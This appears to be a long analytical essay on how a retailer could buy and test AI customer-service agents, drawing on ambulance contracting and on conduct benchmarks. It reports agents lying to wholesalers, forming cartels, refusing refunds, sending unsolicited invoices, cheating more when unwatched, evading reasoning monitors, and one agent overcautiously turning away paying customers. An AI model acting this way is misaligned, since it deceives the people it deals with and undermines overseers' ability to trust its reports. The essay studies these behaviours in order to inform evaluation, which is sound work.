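Suppliers of AI agents can also make easy gains on whatever the contract measures. A supplier can make its agent reply faster without making it more honest, just as an ambulance firm can get its crews on the road eight seconds sooner without hiring better nurses. Stockholm's private ambulance firms looked better than the public company on price and speed. Their disadvantage became clear only when researchers linked the calls to death records.

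The harm from an agent may likewise come late and fall on people outside the contract. A ticket looks resolved when a customer gives up on a valid refund, just as an ambulance job looks complete on the evening a patient is left at home. Unlike ambulance patients, the retailer's customers can go elsewhere, but the retailer may never learn why they left.

Control over later changes matters as much for agents as for prisons. A supplier that hosts an agent keeps that control unless the contract limits it. A retailer that runs a fixed copy of an openly available model on its own servers is more like a government with an employee, because nobody can change the agent without the retailer's permission. But the retailer would have to arrange improvements itself and would still have no control over how the developer trained the model.

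Hart and colleagues assume that the buyer and the contractor are at least partly stuck with each other. A retailer may be able to replace its AI agent much faster than a county can replace an ambulance service, but the threat of being replaced deters a supplier only from cuts the retailer would notice.

Cuts to what the contract leaves out may be easier to notice with AI agents, because copies with the same model and instructions have the same tendencies. Ambulance crews differ in skill and tiredness, so watching one reveals little about another. Suppose supplier A's agent makes false statements in 30 of every 1,000 conversations. A random sample of 200 conversations has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of these. The sample stops being informative if the supplier changes the model or its instructions. Using identical copies also spreads mistakes, because a bad instruction affects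 every conversation at once, while a tired ambulance crew endangers only its own patients.

An agent's log can also be much more complete than an ambulance record. If a crew misses a heart condition, the record may show only a vague diagnosis. A log can contain every message and every request to the payment system, provided the retailer can access and keep it. The retailer could then prove some kinds of misconduct that it otherwise couldn't, and so could write them into the contract. But the log ends with the conversation, so the retailer would have to contact some of the customers who gave up to find out what happened to them, much as Knutsson and Tyrefors had to look beyond the ambulance records.

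The probable cause of the deaths in Stockholm has no direct equivalent in an agent, which doesn't get tired or leave for a better job. But a supplier can still save money by using less computing power per conversation or removing a check before each reply. These changes can take less work than reorganizing shifts, and they save money on every conversation. Buyers of agents therefore can't assume that the supplier has little to cut, which is one of the conditions that favour contracting out. Many suppliers could also spend less on the people who take over difficult cases from the agent, who can be overworked and underpaid like ambulance crews.

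## What tests show about scores and conduct in AI agents

The retailer doesn't know whether a high benchmark score is a sign of good conduct, bad conduct or neither. The weight formulas for small and large buyers depend on the answer. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI models run simulated and real businesses. It publishes how much money each model made and describes how.

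### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It looks for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers customers. The location costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some wholesalers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

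Andon Labs scores the agent on its bank balance at the end of the year and tells it in the instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A lie to a wholesaler appears only in the logs and affects the score only through the money it brings in. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other but are scored separately.

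Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see as it wrote, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each can of soda. It told a competing wholesaler that it paid $1.00, a price its current wholesaler had refused to give. The competitor matched the invented price, so the lie saved 35 cents a can.

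This rule keeps a forgetful model from being labeled dishonest, but it probably misses some lies. If the true price is no longer in view, only the written reasoning can reveal intent, and some models write down less of it than others.

### Balances and conduct compared

The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with its reports on individual models. Each balance is the average of five or six runs in which the agent had no competitors. The price-fixing took place in the Arena or in other simulations with several agents.

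| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to wholesalers; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others in negotiations; formed cartels |
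| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to wholesalers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No lies to wholesalers found; proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to wholesalers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceived wholesalers; falsely told a customer it had paid a refund; tried to fix prices |
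| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; never accepted collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | No deception found; some price-fixing |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a wholesaler; formed cartels |

The detail on Opus 4.6 comes from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The detail on GPT-5.6 Sol's price proposal comes from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

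Andon Labs found no lies by the most profitable model, but the runner-up was the first GPT model it had caught lying to wholesalers. Of the nine models with a stated balance, the six that deceived wholesalers averaged about $10,700 and the other three about $10,900. The correlation between balance and lying is close to zero (−0.03), but with only nine models, the true correlation could easily be 0.6 in either direction. The calculation also treats a model that lied once the same as one that lied constantly. A buyer with no other evidence would have no reason to give the score more or less weight.

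The two groups tie almost entirely because of GPT-6 Astra. Without it, the models with no known lies to wholesalers average about $8,600, or $2,150 less than the others. Astra was also tested in few runs, and an agent that lies in one run out of ten would still complete six runs without lying 53% of the time. All three models in the honest group come from OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of honesty from other differences between OpenAI's models and its competitors'.

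Comparing models from the same developer removes some of that difference. Among Anthropic's models, only Opus 4.8 showed no deception, and it made much less money than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the poor result mostly to incompetence. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also left its vending machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

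Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", though it still trailed Opus 4.7. At "Max" it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which may have made it forget more. Reasoning effort and memory have little to do with honesty, but bargaining may involve it. Opus 4.7 got wholesalers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that advantage could have come from bluffing.

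Claude Fable 5, the next of these models, behaved worse and also scored low. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it citing a made-up lower quote from another distributor to a wholesaler. It still made less money than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

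In the later change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the model stopped colluding and its balance fell by about $1,950. Its refusal to collude can't explain the fall, because both balances come from solo runs, where an agent has no competitors to collude with.

### What the misconduct earned

The soda example shows that lying to a wholesaler can directly increase profit. Refusing refunds earned much less. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a game, and still won. The Japanese technology site TechFeed puts Sol's final balance at roughly $7,400, against $7,000 for Opus 5, so refunds cost Sol about 1.5% of its final balance.

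Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, the third competitor. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in the five Arena games that Andon Labs reported for it. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 finished last. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with what Blockchain News called cleaner tactics, although Opus 4.7 makes about $3,400 more when it plays alone.

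One likely reason is that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, so an agent that stays out of a cartel can undercut its members and take their customers. This discourages collusion but not other misconduct. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of the three colluded, but all of them deceived wholesalers, who could not check an agent's claims against its records.

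At the refund desk, customers can detect some false statements more easily than others. Customers who can see their bank statements can eventually catch an agent that falsely says it has issued a refund, as a wholesaler with access to the agent's invoices could catch an invented quote. But a customer who gives up when the agent cites a 14-day limit may never find out that the retailer has no such limit.

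These comparisons don't show how much money honesty costs, because the models differ in skill as well as conduct. A better experiment would run the same model with and without a rule against lying to wholesalers and compare the balances. If the rule cost Opus 5.5 only a few hundred dollars a year, a supplier would have little reason to resist it, but if it cost several thousand, buyers who rank agents by balance would be giving suppliers a real incentive to allow lying.

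### The instruction to maximize the balance

A critic could object that the agents were only following their instructions, which made the balance the sole measure of success and did not prohibit bluffing. Many people bluff in negotiations, and the wholesalers were simulated. On this view, the agents were playing a game well, and a retailer can learn little from the logs about an agent with ordinary instructions to treat customers fairly.

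The objection has some merit. TechRepublic mentions another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. Agents may therefore behave worse in Vending-Bench than they would for a buyer who gave them sensible instructions. The Arena also gave agents little reason to fear complaints. They could report a rival to the management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that the management might or might not act on it.

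Some agents also justified their conduct by treating the situation as unreal. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as market stabilization.

But the instructions can't explain why the models behaved differently, since they were the same for each model. GPT-6 Astra had the same target as GPT-6 Sol and earned more, with no known lies. A buyer choosing between them can learn something from the logs, even if both would behave better with other instructions. The buyer can't be sure that Astra would still behave better than Sol under those instructions, because a rule against lying might improve Sol a lot and leave Astra unchanged.

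The instructions also resemble what a supplier might write if the retailer paid only for resolved tickets. In that case, the retailer needs to know how an agent behaves when profit is its only target. This matters less if the retailer writes the instructions itself and can stop the supplier from changing them.

The reasons agents gave for behaving well also matter. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well because it expects someone to check may do worse when handling refunds if nobody reads the transcripts.

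Fable 5 would lie and collude, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates, from a single evaluation, that the model's limits depend less on the harm an act does than on how easily someone could detect it. If that is right, such an agent behaves worst where buyers find its conduct hardest to measure.

### The developers' own conduct tests

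Developers also test conduct, and their results don't always agree with Vending-Bench's. According to TechFeed, when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Within a week, the press was reporting that the model had invented quotes and taken part in cartels.

Both findings can be correct, because Opus 5 could deceive rarely across a wide range of situations and still do so often when a lie lowers the price of stock. Even the lowest rate of deception among models may be too high for a particular job. The retailer should give more weight to tests in which misconduct is rewarded, because an agent at its refund desk gets credit for a resolved ticket when it sends a false closing message.

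OpenAI's results agree better with Andon Labs' on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also reports that the model was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Of the two models, Astra had both the higher Vending-Bench balance and the better conduct.

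The same overview also describes tests in which OpenAI instructed models of Astra's class to evade monitoring. The results indicated that the models could get past monitors that read their written reasoning. OpenAI saw no evidence that the models hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and is still investigating.

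This finding matters to buyers who plan to check an agent's conduct by reading its reasoning. If the agent can keep misconduct out of what it writes, reasoning that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence of good conduct. Astra may therefore behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol and still be harder to check. However, few buyers will tell an agent to evade monitoring, and the finding does not establish that Astra would try to do so in ordinary work.

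### Businesses with real customers

When a test uses real money, an agent's misconduct can't be excused on the grounds that nobody gets hurt. In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, in which AI agents start businesses and try to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. The main rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

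| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, and an agent that closed all five businesses on the first morning and spent nothing would have beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

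*AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, adds that Astra based its conclusion that doing nothing was best more on pessimism than on data. Fable 5.2 lost more money but found customers for energy-code reports and same-day funeral programmes. A buyer who wants an agent to build up a business might well prefer it to the winner.

In MMM-Bench, Neon finished last and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to do so because it would be "a false statement about identity". This fits the idea that better-behaved agents also score better, but the ranking depended heavily on how much each model spent, and the false birth dates and the refusal had little effect on it. With three models, five businesses each and a little over three days of trading, the test is too small to show a useful correlation between conduct and scores.

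AI agents can misbehave even when they don't profit from it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, the models sent 2,797 emails, and their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to audit people's software. When its email providers limited how much it could send, it switched to invoices because the payment company Stripe would deliver them. It sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered the work. In its reasoning, it called the unsolicited invoice "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them advertisements for a résumé service, and one recipient reported getting about three a day. Bottleneck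 Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices.

None of the models earned any revenue, so a buyer who compared them on revenue would have treated Qwen 3.8 the same as another model that slept for 40 hours. Low scores therefore don't guarantee good conduct. Qwen and Grok could have been both unscrupulous and bad at business.

The same model can also behave differently in different settings. GPT-5.6 Sol told no known lies to Andon Labs' simulated wholesalers. But when Bottleneck Labs gave it 24 hours to expand a real phone app, it lied, spammed and lost $447, according to the company's summary in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The false claims of completion that Advani counted also varied widely between retail and telecom tasks. The retailer shouldn't assume that an agent with a clean record in one job will keep it in another.

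### Capable agents that recognize a test

Better agents may be better at noticing when they are being tested. If they behave well when they notice, tests will make capable agents look more honest than they are in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an early example from an unfinished benchmark that tempts agents to take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, and Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also has the record score on Epoch AI's general index, so the result looks like good news for buyers who rely on scores.

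The advantage may not carry over to real work. In one of the few environments where Fable 5.2 cheated often, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On a programming task whose flaws were less obviously a trap, Fable 5.2 exploited them and misdescribed some of its solutions. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but estimates that Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

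Anthropic's audits of its own models suggest that the models increasingly treat a situation as a test internally and let this shape a real choice. This happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the more recent Mythos 5.2, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic gave little indication of whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

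The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra wrote about being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this limited what its tests could show. Astra's honest record on Vending-Bench is also harder to interpret, because Astra may have recognized the simulation and because Andon Labs had less written reasoning to check for deliberate lies.

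This could mislead the retailer. Suppose two agents each make 30 false statements per 1,000 real tickets and none on tickets they recognize as tests. The first recognizes 20% of the test tickets, so it makes 24 false statements per 1,000 in the trial. The second scores ten points higher on the benchmark and recognizes 60% of the test tickets, so it makes 12. The retailer would infer that each extra point of score comes with 1.2 fewer false statements per 1,000 tickets, and would raise its weight on the score from $2,000 to $2,600 a point. That increase would be a mistake, because the agents make false statements equally often in real use.

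A test can also make an agent's conduct look worse than it would be with real customers, because an agent may treat customers worse if it thinks they are imaginary. Fable 5 considered doing this with refunds. Recognizing a test can also lower an agent's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 because it spent much of the year wondering whether each event was a trick. It remembered details from the benchmark's published paper, suspected that a wholesaler's bankruptcy was a trap, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

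## Testing conduct before the award

An agent that recognizes a test may look more honest than it is, but a buyer that never tests conduct can judge agents only by price and benchmark score. The retailer already has most of what it needs for a conduct test: old tickets, a written refund policy and a payment system that records what happened.

### Private cases, paid pilots and outside evaluators

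A private test case is a task from the buyer's own work that suppliers haven't seen. The retailer could take an old ticket, remove the customer's details and make the payment system reject the refund. An agent passes if it tells the customer the truth. All bidders face the same cases, which can include situations too rare to turn up in a short trial. But the retailer will find only the faults it thought to look for. If writing and checking a case takes half an hour at $30 an hour, 300 cases cost $4,500, however many suppliers take the test.

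The cases become less useful with reuse, because a supplier that hosts its own agent can keep the conversations from one tender and train on them before the next. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) multiplies a test item's power to tell models apart by 1 − z, where z rises from 0 to 1 as developers learn to predict the item. An item also reveals little if every model passes it. The retailer should therefore write new cases for each tender, not just change the customer's name in old ones. Tabassi and colleagues recommend test environments that differ meaningfully from those in training.

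In a paid pilot, the agent serves some real customers for a few weeks and staff review the logs. This can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but the agent's mistakes affect those customers. At three minutes per conversation and a wage of $30 an hour, reading 1,000 conversations costs $1,500, on top of the supplier's fee and any compensation to customers. A supplier could also use its best model in the pilot and switch to a cheaper one later. The retailer should therefore insist on testing the version it will get, and audit rights in the contract would let it check for changes afterwards.

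Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, describe a way to organize log reviews that scores an agent's result separately from the steps it took. Evaluators first confirm that the log is complete and that they have the right reference material for the task. Software then checks whatever has a definite answer, two language models independently grade the rest, and experts resolve large disagreements. In a trial with three agents and 62 tasks, corrections after expert review lowered all three agents' overall scores.

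At the refund desk, software could check every refund the agent announces against the payment record, while the language models judge whether the agent was grudging. A confident closing message might mislead both models, so staff should also read some conversations on which the models agree.

The retailer can also use a pilot to decide which replies the agent may send without a human check. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert grades to find the rule for releasing answers that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a limit, with a known risk of choosing a bad rule. The grades must cover answers that the rule would release, because staff who read only the tickets on which the agent expressed doubt would learn nothing about the false answers it gave with confidence.

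An independent evaluator can build a larger test than one retailer could, keep the cases secret and compare agents that the retailer never considered. But its general test may not cover the retailer's own policies, and if suppliers pay the evaluator, it has a reason to please them. A supplier also gains more from training its agent to pass a test that influences hundreds of buyers, so the evaluator must replace its cases more often.

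### Minimum standard or points

After measuring conduct, the retailer can award points for it or set a minimum standard. Points let a high benchmark score make up for bad conduct. At the earlier weights of $2,000 for each benchmark point and $500 for each false statement per 1,000 tickets, A's seven-point lead over C is worth $14,000, which is more than the $13,000 penalty for its 26 extra false statements per 1,000 tickets.

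If a false statement really costs only $5, the retailer should accept that exchange. Points suit harms like this, which are frequent, fairly small and can be put right with money. Other examples are a late refund or a needless request for another photograph. Points also reward a supplier for every further improvement.

A minimum standard suits harms that no number of resolved tickets can make up for. The retailer might exclude any agent that reveals one customer's address to another, charges a card without permission or threatens someone who complains. A minimum standard is also safer when outsiders bear the harm, because the retailer's own losses would then understate it.

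If the retailer allows at most five false statements in a trial of 1,000 tickets, C passes with four, while A and B fail regardless of their benchmark scores. But C would get no extra credit for making one false statement instead of four. The cutoff also makes luck more important. An agent that averages four false statements per 1,000 tickets would fail about 21% of such trials, and one that averages eight would pass about 19%.

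Asker and Cantillon's argument against thresholds applies only to those that replace a score, so the retailer could exclude agents for the most serious misconduct and award points for other conduct.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A standard that forbids an incident altogether is hard to verify when the incident is rare. If an agent causes an incident at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of about

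**p = 3/n**

Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even then an agent with that rate would pass 5% of the time. The table shows what the limit means for a buyer that handles a million cases a year.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit on incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
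| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true number of incidents may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. A buyer may be able to tolerate a thousand late refunds a year, but not a thousand leaked addresses. The buyer would have to test three years' worth of cases to lower the limit to one incident a year.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for measuring how often agents damage networks, uses the same rule and needs a few hundred runs per setting to claim a rate below 1%. The limit is higher if graders miss incidents. If they catch only 60%, it rises to 5/n, and 3,000 runs with no detected incidents rule out only rates above one in 600.

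One incident needn't end the test, but the test then needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Showing a rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes 3,000 runs with no incidents and about 4,750 with one. The retailer should decide on the number of runs beforehand, because if it plans 3,000 and extends the test to 4,750 only when it sees one incident, an agent with a rate of one in a thousand has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

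A tester can avoid this problem by using an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs such a limit for the chance that the next run produces a new kind of failure. The retailer could treat its list of faults as long enough, and stop testing, once the limit falls below a threshold it has chosen.

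The 95% level is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead bases the number of runs on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evaluator then needs 915 clean runs for a harm rate of one in 100, and 9,204 for one in 1,000. These numbers assume that a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If a safe model never caused harm, the one-in-1,000 case would take about 4,600 runs.

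The retailer needs fewer test runs if it tests situations where it expects trouble. Suppose the payment system rejects 2% of refunds. After 300 clean runs on rejected refunds, the limit is one false statement per 100 such tickets, or one per 5,000 tickets overall. Random tickets would need 15,000 clean runs to give the same limit. However, the 300 runs cover only false statements about rejected refunds, and the retailer must know how often refunds are rejected to calculate the overall limit.

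### When clean runs prove less

The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases that the agent will meet in service. Suppose the retailer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times. If an agent behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Over a million cases, that means up to 30,000 incidents instead of 1,000. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between versions, the 3,000 runs would be equivalent to only about 770 independent ones. A pilot in one quiet week doesn't match the mix of cases in service, because it contains no Christmas returns.

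Published safety results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used as n in the formula. A result of "0%" reported without the number of runs may not mean zero incidents, since four in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

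More runs can't help if an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because the calculation covers only its conduct in tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates limits on what agents with dangerous capabilities can achieve, but warns that these limits depend on assumptions the audits don't check, including that test results carry over to actual use. A pilot with real customers makes that assumption more plausible, but the retailer still has to compare the results with the agent's conduct in service.

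### The conduct test as a target

If the retailer scores false statements, suppliers have a reason to reduce them. But an agent can mislead without saying anything false. After a failed refund, it might write that "refunds usually take five days", which is true but leaves the customer waiting for money that isn't coming. If agents do this instead of making false statements, the score improves but customers are no better off. Suppliers may also neglect conduct that remains unscored, such as how the agent treats couriers.

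A broader measure is harder to satisfy this way. The retailer could ask a sample of customers what they believed when the conversation ended, then check their answers against the payment record. It could also publish a list of ten kinds of conduct and, after the bids arrive, pick three at random to test. Suppliers would then have some reason to work on all ten. However, random selection makes the award depend more on chance, and conduct missing from the list still has no weight.

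### Who pays for a test that everyone can use

A buyer that pays for a good conduct test gets only part of the benefit, because other buyers can use the results. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer of benchmarks receives a share α of their value and stops investing when α times the extra value equals the extra cost. It therefore invests too little whenever α is below 1.

Suppose a test with n cases has a total value of $6,000 × √n, shared equally by ten buyers, and each case costs $100. The best test for the group has 900 cases. A buyer acting alone gets a tenth of the value and would pay for only nine cases. If all ten split the cost of the larger test, each pays $9,000 for a benefit of $18,000. But a buyer that drops out can still use the results. The other nine would then pay for 729 cases, and the buyer that dropped out would get a benefit of $16,200 without paying.

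A central body can solve this by charging every user or spending public money. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent evaluators, and list funding models as a subject for research. The US government took some steps toward shared testing in 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, runs a platform called USAi where agencies can try AI models before buying them. In March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) that one of its AI centers would help develop the platform's tests. The partners also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies, which GSA expects to reduce duplicated work and costs.

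USAi was free at first but now charges a platform fee plus usage costs (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, 2026). A GSA official said the agency handles testing centrally because agencies running separate pilots kept solving the same problems. GSA's new contract clause also reserves the government's right to test models for truthfulness and safety (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

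Private buyers can use two NIST drafts to help build their own tests, though neither supplies a ready-made one. The first, issued in January, covers automated benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), issued in August, describes a method for designing customized assessments.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program comes closer to a shared test. According to NIST (2026), organizations submit private data and a task, and NIST runs models on them and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. A group of retailers could in principle submit refund cases, but the program is in its initial phase, accepts few new tests, and relies on developers to volunteer their models. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics and video events as the first subjects, and caution against expecting similar results on new tasks.

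The center that works with GSA has also become less useful to outsiders. Now called CAISSI, it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the first benchmark from its partnership with the company Scale AI concerns chemistry risks.

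None of these schemes yet gives a retailer a ready-made test of honesty toward customers. Retailers could fund one through a trade association with mandatory dues. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing a benchmark's procedures while protecting its live items, and the association could likewise publish its grading rules and protect its cases. Each retailer would still need some private cases for its own refund policy.

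## Past performance as part of the score

A supplier can pass every conduct test, win the contract, and then remove the check that kept its agent honest. A retailer that buys every year can count this against the supplier in the next tender without proving anything in court.

### When good standing is worth more than cheating

Suppose a supplier can save s by neglecting quality this year, and good standing brings it an expected profit of R in each later year. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a dollar next year is worth today. If cheating costs the supplier its good standing for ever, it does better to behave well when

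s ≤ R × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently **δ ≥ s/(s + R)**

In *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025) derive a condition of this form for two suppliers whose costs vary from one tender to the next. Each supplier's basic cost is low with probability β and otherwise higher by Δ. A supplier makes a profit only when its own cost is low and its rival's is high, so R = β(1 − β)Δ.

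Suppose running the refund desk costs each supplier either $60,000 or $100,000 a year, with equal probability, and checking the payment system before announcing refunds costs another $8,000. Then R is a quarter of $40,000, or $10,000, and δ must be at least 8,000/18,000, or about 0.44.

The discount factor, δ, also accounts for the chance that the retailer stops buying. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents and there is a 60% chance of another tender, δ is 0.54. The supplier then has about $11,700 of future profit at stake and keeps the checks. If the chance of another tender is 40%, δ falls to 0.36 and the future profit at stake falls to about $5,600, so the supplier drops the checks.

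Both results assume that the retailer always notices cheating. At a discount factor of 0.54, it must catch at least 68% of cheating for the threat to work. The supplier also needs a profit worth protecting. If the gap between high and low costs were $16,000, R would be $4,000 and δ would have to reach 0.67. A retailer that gives measured quality less credit to reduce the supplier's profit, as Che advised, may therefore have less influence over conduct it can't enforce.

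### The size and length of a handicap

*Public procurement with unverifiable quality* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017), an earlier paper by the same three economists, describes how a buyer could penalize a supplier for poor quality without banning it. The buyer commits in advance to adding a handicap to that supplier's bids when it compares offers in later tenders. If the supplier wins, the buyer pays only the bid.

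At the refund desk, the handicap must exceed $8,000 to have any effect, because a supplier in bad standing will skip the checks anyway and can bid $8,000 less. Each dollar above that offsets part of the supplier's cost advantage, which could be as much as $40,000, so a handicap just above $48,000 prevents it from winning. The table shows what a permanent handicap would do.

| Handicap | δ needed to deter cheating | Average price if the retailer applies it | Tenders in which the winner makes the checks |
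|---|---|---|---|
| None, both in good standing | – | $98,000 | All |
| $28,000 | 0.62 | $106,000 | 3 in 4 |
| Just above $48,000 | 0.44 | $128,000 | All |

The price rises because the rival, with no real competitor to beat, can bid up to its opponent's cost plus the handicap. A third supplier in good standing would limit the increase.

A full handicap need not be permanent. At a discount factor of 0.54, a one-year full handicap costs the supplier $5,400, less than it saved by cheating. A two-year one costs about $8,300, just enough to outweigh that saving. The $28,000 handicap would be too weak at that discount factor however long it lasted. Albano and colleagues found that handicaps of various sizes and durations can secure the quality the buyer wants, and that some leave the punished supplier in the competition.

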